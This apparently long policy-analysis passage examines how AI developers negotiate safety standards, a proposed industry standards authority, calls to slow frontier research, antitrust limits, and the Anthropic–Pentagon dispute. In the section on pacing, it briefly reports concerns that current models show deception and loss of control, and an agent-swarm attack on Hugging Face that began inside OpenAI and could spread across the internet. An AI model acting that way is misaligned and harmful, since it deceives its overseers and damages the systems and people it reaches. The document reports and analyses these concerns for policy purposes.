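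The White House seemed interested at first. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) collects press reports from that month. On 1 July the Financial Times reported that officials were in advanced talks with developers about voluntary standards for new models. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA. On 27 July The Information reported that officials had sent the developers draft standards for comment.

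Officials also drafted an executive order for a regulator that government and industry would run together, but President Donald Trump never signed it. (He did sign the June order on voluntary reviews, which does not create a regulator.) The Information reported that the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed it, according to the Chinese journalist 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The outlet also reported that the draft lacked support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

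Both explanations may be right. Zuckerberg and Huang spoke often with Trump, so their opposition could have persuaded officials or given those who already disliked the plan a reason to drop it. The evidence comes from unnamed people and can't show which happened, but it suggests that the two men, whom nobody had yet asked to sign anything, may have helped block a body that three of their competitors wanted. An opt-in agreement lets willing companies go ahead when a rival refuses, but it doesn't help if they need the government to act and the rival can persuade the president.

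### A standards authority without the government

李 writes that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three were already discussing a safety standards body before Amodei published his essay. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

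The proposed body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which could be its most useful task. For example, it could define "independent" or set a minimum testing period, which the companies left open in both 2023 and 2026.

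In September the working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who had been President Joe Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Nobody had yet approached some of the candidates.

Membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models, although the authority could include them once their models crossed a threshold. The authority would set that threshold, so its founders would help decide when their competitors had to be tested.

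The group also disagreed over whether the authority should run its own tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests advanced models. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the growing workload and wanted to add more tests, but they had not settled who would run which tests. If both bodies test for the same dangers, a developer might have to face two reviews, or might choose to publicise the more favourable one.

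FINRA has powers that the new authority would lack. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and approves its rules. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business, whereas a developer that disliked one of the authority's standards could leave and keep selling its models. Stan notes that the founders have not set out any enforcement powers.

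The accord requires signatories to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the authority that is supposed to certify auditors may not open until 2027. Most public accounts of the authority date from September, so it is unclear how many of these questions the three companies have since settled.

### How long the Frontier Model Forum took

The developers have set up a joint body before. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they promised at the White House to create or join a forum for shared safety standards. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and potentially dangerous capabilities.

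Reaching that agreement took about twenty months from the Forum's launch, although the subject was one of the easier ones. A developer that learns of a new way to break a model's safeguards can protect its own products, and nobody has to delay a release. But members must describe their own weaknesses to competitors, so they need rules on who may see the information and what they may do with it.

The Forum spent the twenty months hiring staff, publishing guidance and funding safety research as well as negotiating this agreement. Still, if the new authority opened in January 2027 and took as long to produce its first agreement, the companies would sign it in September 2028.

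The developers might move faster this time, because they already know one another through the Forum and the attack on Hugging Face has made the danger less abstract. But the authority would also try to take on harder work, such as testing models and judging auditors. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body.

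### The call for a slower pace

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei linked to in his essay. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they want the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. They worry that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone and don't yet have a way to slow down together.

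The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Because the statement asks only for the ability to slow down, people who disagree about whether to do so could all sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to design the tools for slowing down voluntarily before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take.

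Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow down, for two reasons. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He doesn't think a slowdown would have helped in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models show those problems clearly enough to study, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This addresses the common objection that nobody knows what to do with the time during a pause. The benefit still depends on what the companies do during the slowdown, since a developer that stopped training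 for six months and moved its safety researchers to product work would gain very little safety.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and on 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stan. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but he doubted that research would slow and thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI.

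Other leaders rejected the idea. Huang called the warnings "irresponsible" and said predictions of humanity's destruction had no scientific basis. Zuckerberg wanted each laboratory to set its own pace. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The companies that favour a slowdown could start without the others, but investors may not reward restraint, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its sale while it works on safety. A developer that slows down alone also loses customers to a rival that may be less careful. Anthropic, by contrast, lost little by going first with evaluators.

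### Checking a limit and covering foreign rivals

If the leading developers agreed to wait three months before training their next models, each would have a reason to start early in secret, because the first to break the agreement would gain a three-month lead over the rest.

In Fearon's condition for keeping a promise, r × Δ ≤ ln [(a + c) / (a − z)], whether the promise holds depends on how long cheating takes to detect (Δ). Suppose a developer values a gain one year away at half of the same gain today, which makes its discount rate (r) about 0.69. It earns 4 a year from the agreement (z), could earn 10 by cheating (a), and would lose 2 a year if the agreement collapsed (c). The right-hand side is ln (12 / 6), also about 0.69, so the agreement holds if the others would notice cheating within a year.

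If AI systems became much better at research, so that a secret training run was worth 20 a year instead of 10, the others would have to notice it within about five and a half months. Faster AI progress makes a limit more useful but leaves less time to catch anyone who breaks it.

This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement on pace. An evaluator working inside a company could notice a large training run within days. But under their present contracts, evaluators are supposed to publish findings about safety, while a pace agreement would need them to tell rivals promptly if a company broke it. METR's first OpenAI assessment also covers one chosen run, so it isn't designed to find a secret one. Every company in the agreement would need evaluators, including those whose leaders oppose a slowdown.

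Foreign rivals are a separate problem. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and both improve at the same speed. If the Americans slow to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month and all of it in a year and a half. If export controls also held the Chinese developers to three-quarters of their former speed, the lead would last three years.

Amodei accepts this reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Those measures would make a slowdown safer for American companies, but they also make it harder to get China to join one. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, described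 the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei does not expect China to accept a limit on speed soon. He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. Getting rival countries to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but satellite images of a data centre can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

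### What antitrust law allows

Even if the companies trusted one another, an agreement between them might break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. For many agreements between competitors, American courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. But they generally treat plain agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' reasons.

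A joint promise to delay new models looks a lot like a restriction on output, because customers would have to wait longer for more capable products from every leading supplier at once. The companies could reply that their existing models remained on sale and that the delay made the next ones safer. A court might agree to weigh those arguments, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, who said that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that the engineers couldn't replace that choice with their own view of safety.

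A closer precedent for slowing research is the Justice Department's 1969 lawsuit accusing the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without a trial. The AI developers would have the opposite purpose, to reduce a danger to the public, but they would still be competitors agreeing to develop a technology more slowly. Executives who break the Sherman Act can go to prison, and private parties can sue for three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may advise against testing in court whether a safety purpose makes such an agreement legal.

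Common safety standards raise fewer antitrust problems than coordination on pace. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg. Those talks appeared to cover cooperation on safety and not a joint slowdown, so his view is compatible with that of Amodei, who wrote only that "some forms of coordination" on pace were legally challenging. The Frontier Model Forum's members also signed their 2025 agreement without a special antitrust exemption for AI.

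The loss of government oversight may also increase antitrust risk. Courts have protected some rules of financial self-regulators from antitrust claims because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised them. A standards authority run by the companies alone could not make that argument. If its standards kept a competitor out of the market, the competitor could sue.

Reports differ on how broad an antitrust exemption the developers want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety work. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration suspects them of protecting their market position, as Koenig's headline shows. The White House had told three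 of these companies to agree on standards among themselves, but it evidently doesn't want them to coordinate the pace of AI development.

### The carve-out in the defence bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a much narrower exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Congress gave similar protection in 2015 to companies that exchange information about cyberattacks.

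The fate of the proposal is uncertain. Bloomberg's source said in September that lawmakers had folded it into the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption there earlier in the year, which leaves open whether it survived later bargaining. The bill was still under negotiation on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By then Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had turned attention to chip exports, and lawmakers were trying to add new export controls to the same bill.

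If the exemption becomes law, it will protect roughly the kind of exchange that the Forum's members already agreed to in 2025. Companies might share more once their lawyers are less worried. But two developers that agreed to delay their models would be no better protected, because the exemption covers sharing information, not agreements to limit output.

### Who writes the rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but his objection is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Straits Times.

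It is hard to dismiss this as hostility to safety, because Cohere signed both the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments and published its safety framework on time. Three of the richest developers could also write standards that suit their own size without meaning any harm. Google can easily afford to host a permanent team of evaluators, but doing so is a large expense for a company with a few hundred staff.

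The current plan partly protects smaller developers, since the first assessments would cover only the most capable models. But companies outside the authority would have no say in its early standards, and customers or governments might later require every developer to meet them. Admitting more companies would make the rules fairer but would probably slow the work.

A law would avoid some of these difficulties. Congress could require audits or even limit pace, and developers could obey without making an agreement with one another. Cohere and Meta would have to comply on the same terms as Anthropic. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make the largest frontier developers undergo outside audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Lehane said OpenAI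 supported the two representatives' proposed framework.

Trahan is now reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The government would learn how fast the companies were moving, but the bill would not limit their pace.

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they may get help from some Republicans but that Trump resists anything he thinks could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, so the Democrats, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

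## How safety commitments differ from aid and competitive terms

Anthropic and OpenAI quickly agreed on terms with outside evaluators, while the call for a slower pace produced no agreement. Mostly the same people discussed both ideas, so the participants and the political moment can't explain much of the difference. Some of it probably comes from how each idea would affect the companies' competitive positions.

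### Three deals between two developers

Imagine two developers, Alder and Birch, that share a market worth 10 points a year. Alder is ahead and earns 7. Birch earns 3.

Suppose two AI companies are negotiating. They could both promise to hire outside auditors. An audit costs each company 1 unit of money a year and brings it 2, because accidents become rarer and customers trust it more. The companies could also share a government grant of 4 units a year for computing power, which they receive only if they agree how to divide it.

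Alder and Birch could instead limit how fast they improve their models, which is worth 3 a year to each company in reduced danger. If both slow equally, Alder keeps its lead. If they agree on a ceiling that neither may pass, Birch catches up and they split the market evenly.

| Outcome | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 7 | 3 |
| Both hire auditors | 8 | 4 |
| Alder takes 3 of the grant, Birch takes 1 | 10 | 4 |
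| Alder takes 1 of the grant, Birch takes 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Both slow equally | 10 | 6 |
| Both stop at the same ceiling | 8 | 8 |

Neither company has a reason to hold out over the audit. Each year of delay lowers each company's payoff by 1, and waiting can't bring a better deal because the example allows only one kind of audit.

With the grant, by contrast, a company that refuses a share of 1 and waits for 3 loses 1 a year during the dispute, then gains an extra 2 a year if the other gives in. Either company would therefore recover the loss from a year's wait within six months of the other giving in. An even split is at least an obvious way to settle the dispute.

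Either version of the pace limit leaves both companies better off than no agreement. But Alder gets 2 more a year from equal slowing than from the ceiling, and Birch gets 2 more a year from the ceiling. This is the waiting contest in Fearon's model, and Alder, the leader, loses less by waiting. A year without a limit leaves Alder 1 worse off than accepting the version it likes less, and leaves Birch 3 worse off. If the other side then gives in, Alder recovers its loss in six months and Birch in eighteen.

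The two sides would have much less to argue about if neither knew who would be ahead when the limit began, because with an even chance of leading, each would expect a payoff of 8 from either version. A pace limit may therefore be easiest to agree on long before anyone needs it, although its terms are also hardest to specify then.

These payoffs are invented, and real bargains differ in more ways than payoffs. The table shows what one would expect of each kind.

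| | Safety commitments | Aid terms | Competitive terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes hands | Often nothing, since each party changes its own conduct | Money, computing power, staff or expertise | Customers, a lead, or control over a technology |
| Who gains if the other side gives way | Often both sides | Mostly the recipient | Mostly the rival, for as long as the term lasts |
| Can one refusal block the deal? | Not if it is opt-in | Yes, if everyone must approve a common total | Usually, since few parties will accept a limit alone |
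| How exact is the text? | It can stay vague if nobody enforces it | It needs an amount and a date | It needs a threshold and someone to judge it |
| What can outsiders verify? | Published documents, but rarely conduct inside a company | Payments, but not always their real value | Sales and releases, but hardly any research |
| How does a party leave? | It publishes a new policy | It stops paying | It breaks a contract or gets the other side's consent |

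### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise that combined aid with a limit on competition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

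OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years, but it did not say who would estimate that chance. The rival would know most about its own progress but had no duty to share that information. The promise would also not apply if OpenAI decided that the rival was not value-aligned, however close the rival was to succeeding.

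OpenAI left the remaining details to "case-by-case agreements". It would have to settle whether to stop training models or only stop selling them, and whether to assist with staff, computing power or money. Its investors would want to know what they would get in return. The negotiations would start when AGI was perhaps two years away, so each month of argument would leave less time for safety work.

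The vagueness is defensible because in 2018 nobody knew which company would be ahead or what kind of help it would need, so detailed terms would have been guesses. OpenAI was also in roughly the position of Alder and Birch before they know who leads, so it gave up little by making the promise. It would give up much more by keeping the promise now. By October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake that OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion. That implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole business, which OpenAI would have to stop running in its usual way to keep the promise.

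The promise's present status is unclear. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, listed the promise and the rest of the Charter as surviving the 2025 restructuring. But in April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise, and Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. OpenAI may not have formally withdrawn the Charter, but a rival would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

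### Money for AI in poorer countries

Proposals to fund AI in poorer countries are closer to ordinary aid. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an advisory body to the UN secretary-general recommended a global fund for AI. Governments and companies could contribute money or resources such as computing time. Secretary-General António Guterres told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that the fund's target was $3 billion.

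Supporters of AI aid argue that researchers need computers and data to adapt a model to their own languages or test it in them. A government without AI specialists will also have little to contribute to safety talks. Sceptics can reply that many rich countries are cutting aid, so money for AI may come out of budgets for health or clean water. Computing time from one cloud company may also leave the recipient dependent on it, which would turn aid into a competitive advantage for the donor.

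Donors can start without agreeing on a total. At the Paris summit in 2025, governments, companies and foundations launched Current AI, a partnership that funds AI in the public interest, with $400 million and hoped to reach $2.5 billion over five years. Anyone could join later, and a government that gave nothing didn't hold up the others, but nobody outside the partnership had to contribute.

Governments took the harder route with climate finance by trying to agree on one sum for everybody. In 2009, rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020, but according to the OECD, they first reached that level in 2022. In 2015, governments agreed to set a higher goal before 2025, and their experts began preparatory talks in 2022.

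The deadline for the new goal was COP29, the UN climate conference in Baku, which was due to end on Friday 22 November 2024. On Thursday the draft still had an X where the amount should be. On Friday the Azerbaijani hosts proposed $250 billion a year by 2035. Delegates from small islands and the poorest countries walked out of a meeting on Saturday. Early on Sunday, the conference adopted a goal of $300 billion.

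Two figures emerged in the last three days, after nearly three years of preparation had produced none. Both sides had reasons to wait. Recipients would have treated an early offer as the minimum, and a recipient that lowered its demand early would have struggled to raise it again. Rich governments pointed to tight budgets and wanted countries such as China to pay too. Developing countries replied that rich ones had caused most past emissions, and asked for $1.3 trillion a year. They got that figure only as a wider aim that includes private investment.

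Waiting another year looked worse for the recipients than for the donors. Americans had just elected Donald Trump, who had promised to leave the Paris climate agreement, so a later conference might have offered less. India's delegate objected strongly to the result, but only after the conference president had declared it adopted.

COP29 finished late only partly because of money. It worked by consensus, and the previous year's conference also ran over time, mainly because of a dispute about fossil fuels. Thursday's draft, which had an X in place of a figure, is better evidence that bargaining over a sum encourages delay.

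The value of aid can also be hard to verify. The OECD counted $116 billion in climate finance for 2022, while Oxfam put its real value at no more than $35 billion, mainly because much of it was loans that recipients have to repay. A similar dispute could arise over computing time given to an AI fund, since a cloud company could count it at list price even if the machines would otherwise have been idle.

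### Microsoft, OpenAI and the power to declare AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI spent much of 2025 arguing over a contract that affected their positions for years. Under a 2019 clause, Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board determined that the company had achieved AGI. The clause began as a safeguard against one profit-driven company controlling a technology that could change the world, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

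OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, a step towards selling shares to the public, and wanted to reduce Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its rights after 2030. It withheld approval to pressure OpenAI, which refused to drop the clause.

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) reported that it worried about OpenAI declaring AGI too early. Microsoft could have sued over a declaration made in bad faith, but Futurism pointed out that a lawsuit might have lasted years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called self-declared milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed a much harder test, global economic growth of 10% a year.

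OpenAI could reply that Microsoft had accepted the clause and that the clause's original purpose still mattered. Sam Altman also thought AGI was close, so the clause might soon have had real effects. But it was useful to OpenAI even if AGI was far away. According to Tom's Hardware, someone quoted by the Financial Times called it "a negotiating chit".

The companies changed who could decide that AGI had arrived, and what would follow, several times.

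| Agreement | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft can lose access to new technology |
| 2023, "sufficient AGI" | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approves | Microsoft's exclusive rights end |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and independent experts verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights and share of revenue end |
| April 2026 | Apparently nobody | Apparently nothing |

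"Sufficient AGI" meant AI capable of earning the maximum profits that OpenAI owed its investors. The Decoder puts Microsoft's share of that maximum at $92 billion in 2023, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a total of about $100 billion for the earliest investors. A profit figure is more exact than a comparison with human workers, but the board would still have had to predict what a system could earn.

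According to Tom's Hardware, $10 billion of SoftBank's investment depended on Microsoft and OpenAI reaching an agreement before the end of 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* reported that they signed a non-binding memorandum in September. They signed a full agreement on 28 October, 64 days before the deadline, so SoftBank's money may have kept them negotiating without forcing a last-minute deal.

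Microsoft and OpenAI also had many terms to trade. Microsoft supported the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. A contest over relative position is easier to settle when each side can give up something the other values more than it does.

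The companies' announcement was precise only about the commercial terms. Microsoft's rights would cover models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the companies did not explain what those guardrails were. The contract may define them.

The expert panel lasted six months. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared this would break the two companies' contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

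Willison and The Decoder both read those words as the end of the AGI clause. If they are right, the companies settled their dispute over who should judge AGI by making the judgement irrelevant to their contract. This made commercial sense, but it also removed what was left of the original safeguard. Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, whether or not they are AGI.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

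The US Defense Department started using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025. That September, it insisted on access to them for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic later told a court that it had agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Although the Department of War was Anthropic's customer rather than its competitor, Anthropic's limits on use still worked as competitive terms, because they affected who controlled a valuable technology and which developers could sell it to the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei said the department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use".

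Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails for months. Amodei's illness in December 2025 helped delay the talks for weeks, according to Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*. The Pentagon finally gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on 27 February 2026, after which it would end the partnership and label the company a supply chain risk, ARY News reported in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Amodei refused the day before the deadline.

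A department spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement, according to DW. Those were the only uses Anthropic still wanted to prohibit, so the two sides seemed close to agreement. But Fortune (2026) suggested that they might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Anthropic also complained that the department's last offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The two sides might have agreed on every use planned for the next year and still disagreed about who could change the plan.

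The department argued that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use lawful tools. It also feared that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael later asked who supplies the department "besides weapons developers". He argued that if those suppliers can't use Claude for their work, it is a risk to the supply chain.

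Amodei replied that AI was not yet reliable enough to control weapons without people. He said the department had declined an offer of joint research to improve its reliability, and that his two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude. He also said the department contradicted itself by calling Anthropic a security risk while treating Claude as essential to national security.

Accounts of Anthropic's final position differ. In November, Michael said the company prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two exceptions in its petition. He may have been describing an earlier policy or reading the exceptions broadly.

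On 4 March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as retaliation for the company's views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

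A deadline with a serious penalty did not produce an agreement here, perhaps because both sides thought they could manage without one. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label covered only their use of Claude in work for the department. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but investors still valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November.

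The department could look for other suppliers, but a customer that depends on a model can't replace it immediately, whatever threats it makes. The department used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks failed.

### Where the categories break down

Anthropic saw its two limits as safety measures, but the department saw them as a supplier's attempt to control military decisions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why". Terms in a negotiation can also be classified by their effects rather than their motives, since a party with good motives can still propose a term that heavily burdens its rival.

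Even the audit promise can become a competitive term. Suppose Alder's model is above the audit threshold and Birch's is just below it. The audit delays Alder's releases, and customers worth 2 a year move to Birch. Alder then gets 6, less than the 7 it earns without an agreement, so it refuses. If a different test covered only Birch, Alder would get 9 and Birch would get 2, so Birch would refuse.

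Real developers have similar reasons to argue over thresholds, including the one that would bring Meta under the proposed standards authority. The 2025 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI limited how much computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI from OpenAI's technology, and set the limit well above the size of existing systems. The limit could look like a safety measure, but it also protected OpenAI from a rival using OpenAI's methods.

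Aid can also help persuade countries to join a treaty. China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1990 its members created a $160 million fund to help poorer countries replace those chemicals, and agreed to increase it to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them another reason to join.

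No AI case is as clear. The New Delhi declaration offered poorer countries more on access to AI than earlier summits had, and far more governments endorsed it. But it required so little that those governments might have endorsed it without the offer.

There is good evidence that safety commitments are easier to leave than contracts, which give the other side some control over the exit. In April 2026, OpenAI left its promise to assist a rival out of its new principles without needing anyone's consent, but it had to negotiate with Microsoft that same month to change their contract.

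Some other differences depend more on an agreement's form than on its subject. One refusal could block the climate goal but not Current AI's funding, although both concerned money. Form also affects how vague a safety text is. The European code is long and specific because it fills in the details of a law.

Safety commitments plausibly give the parties less reason to hold out, but this is not proven. Microsoft withheld its approval when its long-term position was at stake, as the Alder example would lead us to expect. However, the quick safety agreements were also voluntary and mostly undemanding, and may have been quick for that reason. Even the contrast between evaluators and pace has another possible explanation, because only the limit on pace needs rivals to agree.

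The proposed standards authority could provide better evidence, because its three founders have to agree on common testing rules. If they settle the tests quickly but argue for months over which companies the tests cover, competition rather than safety will have caused the delay.

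## Who may say yes and who does the work: decision rights and staffing

The three founders of the proposed standards authority must all agree on its testing rules, so any one of them can hold up the other two. Other groups let a large majority decide, leave the wording to a chair, or let each party decide for itself whether to sign.

| Rule | Who can block a text | Who has to follow it | Example |
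|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity or consensus | Any party | Every party | Decisions of the World Trade Organization |
| Qualified majority | A minority above a set size | Every party, including those that voted against | Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol |
| Chair's text | Whoever has to approve the chair's work | Whoever signs, or whoever the approving body can bind | The European code |
| Opt-in signature | Nobody | Signatories only | The White House accord |

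A draft is much more likely to pass under a majority rule than under a rule that requires every party to accept. If each of sixteen parties has a 90% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all sixteen accept is 19%, but the chance that at least eleven (about two-thirds) accept is above 99%. Under a majority rule, the drafter can therefore ask for more. Even if each party has only a 70% chance of accepting a demanding text, the chance that at least eleven accept is about 66%, while the chance that all sixteen accept is less than 1%.

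The drawback is that up to five parties have to follow a rule they voted against, which few governments or companies agree to in advance.

### Tightening the Montreal Protocol without a new treaty

Governments did agree to it in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Scientists were still working out what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, so the first cuts might have proved too small. The negotiators therefore included a procedure for "adjustments", which change the size or timing of cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers.

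Under the *Montreal Protocol*, expert panels review the science and the available substitutes. The secretariat must then send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet. The parties must try to reach consensus, and a two-thirds majority can decide only if that fails. No parliament has to ratify the adjustment. It binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, under the article quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

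In 1990 the parties used this procedure to turn a planned 50% cut in CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, into a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

The Copenhagen meeting allows an unusually direct comparison because the parties also adopted an amendment there that added new chemicals and, unlike the adjustments, needed ratification. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments were binding on all parties. They took effect in September 1993, about ten months after the meeting. The amendment took about nineteen months and applied only to countries that had ratified it, which China and India did not do until 2003. The gap probably arose partly because industry was using some of the newly added chemicals as substitutes for CFCs.

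States accepted the procedure largely because they had limited it. Parties can't use it to add a chemical, so a government knew in 1987 which industries a vote could affect. Large consumers also had protection, because the two-thirds majority originally had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The United States and the European Community together consumed more than half, so no vote could pass if both opposed it.

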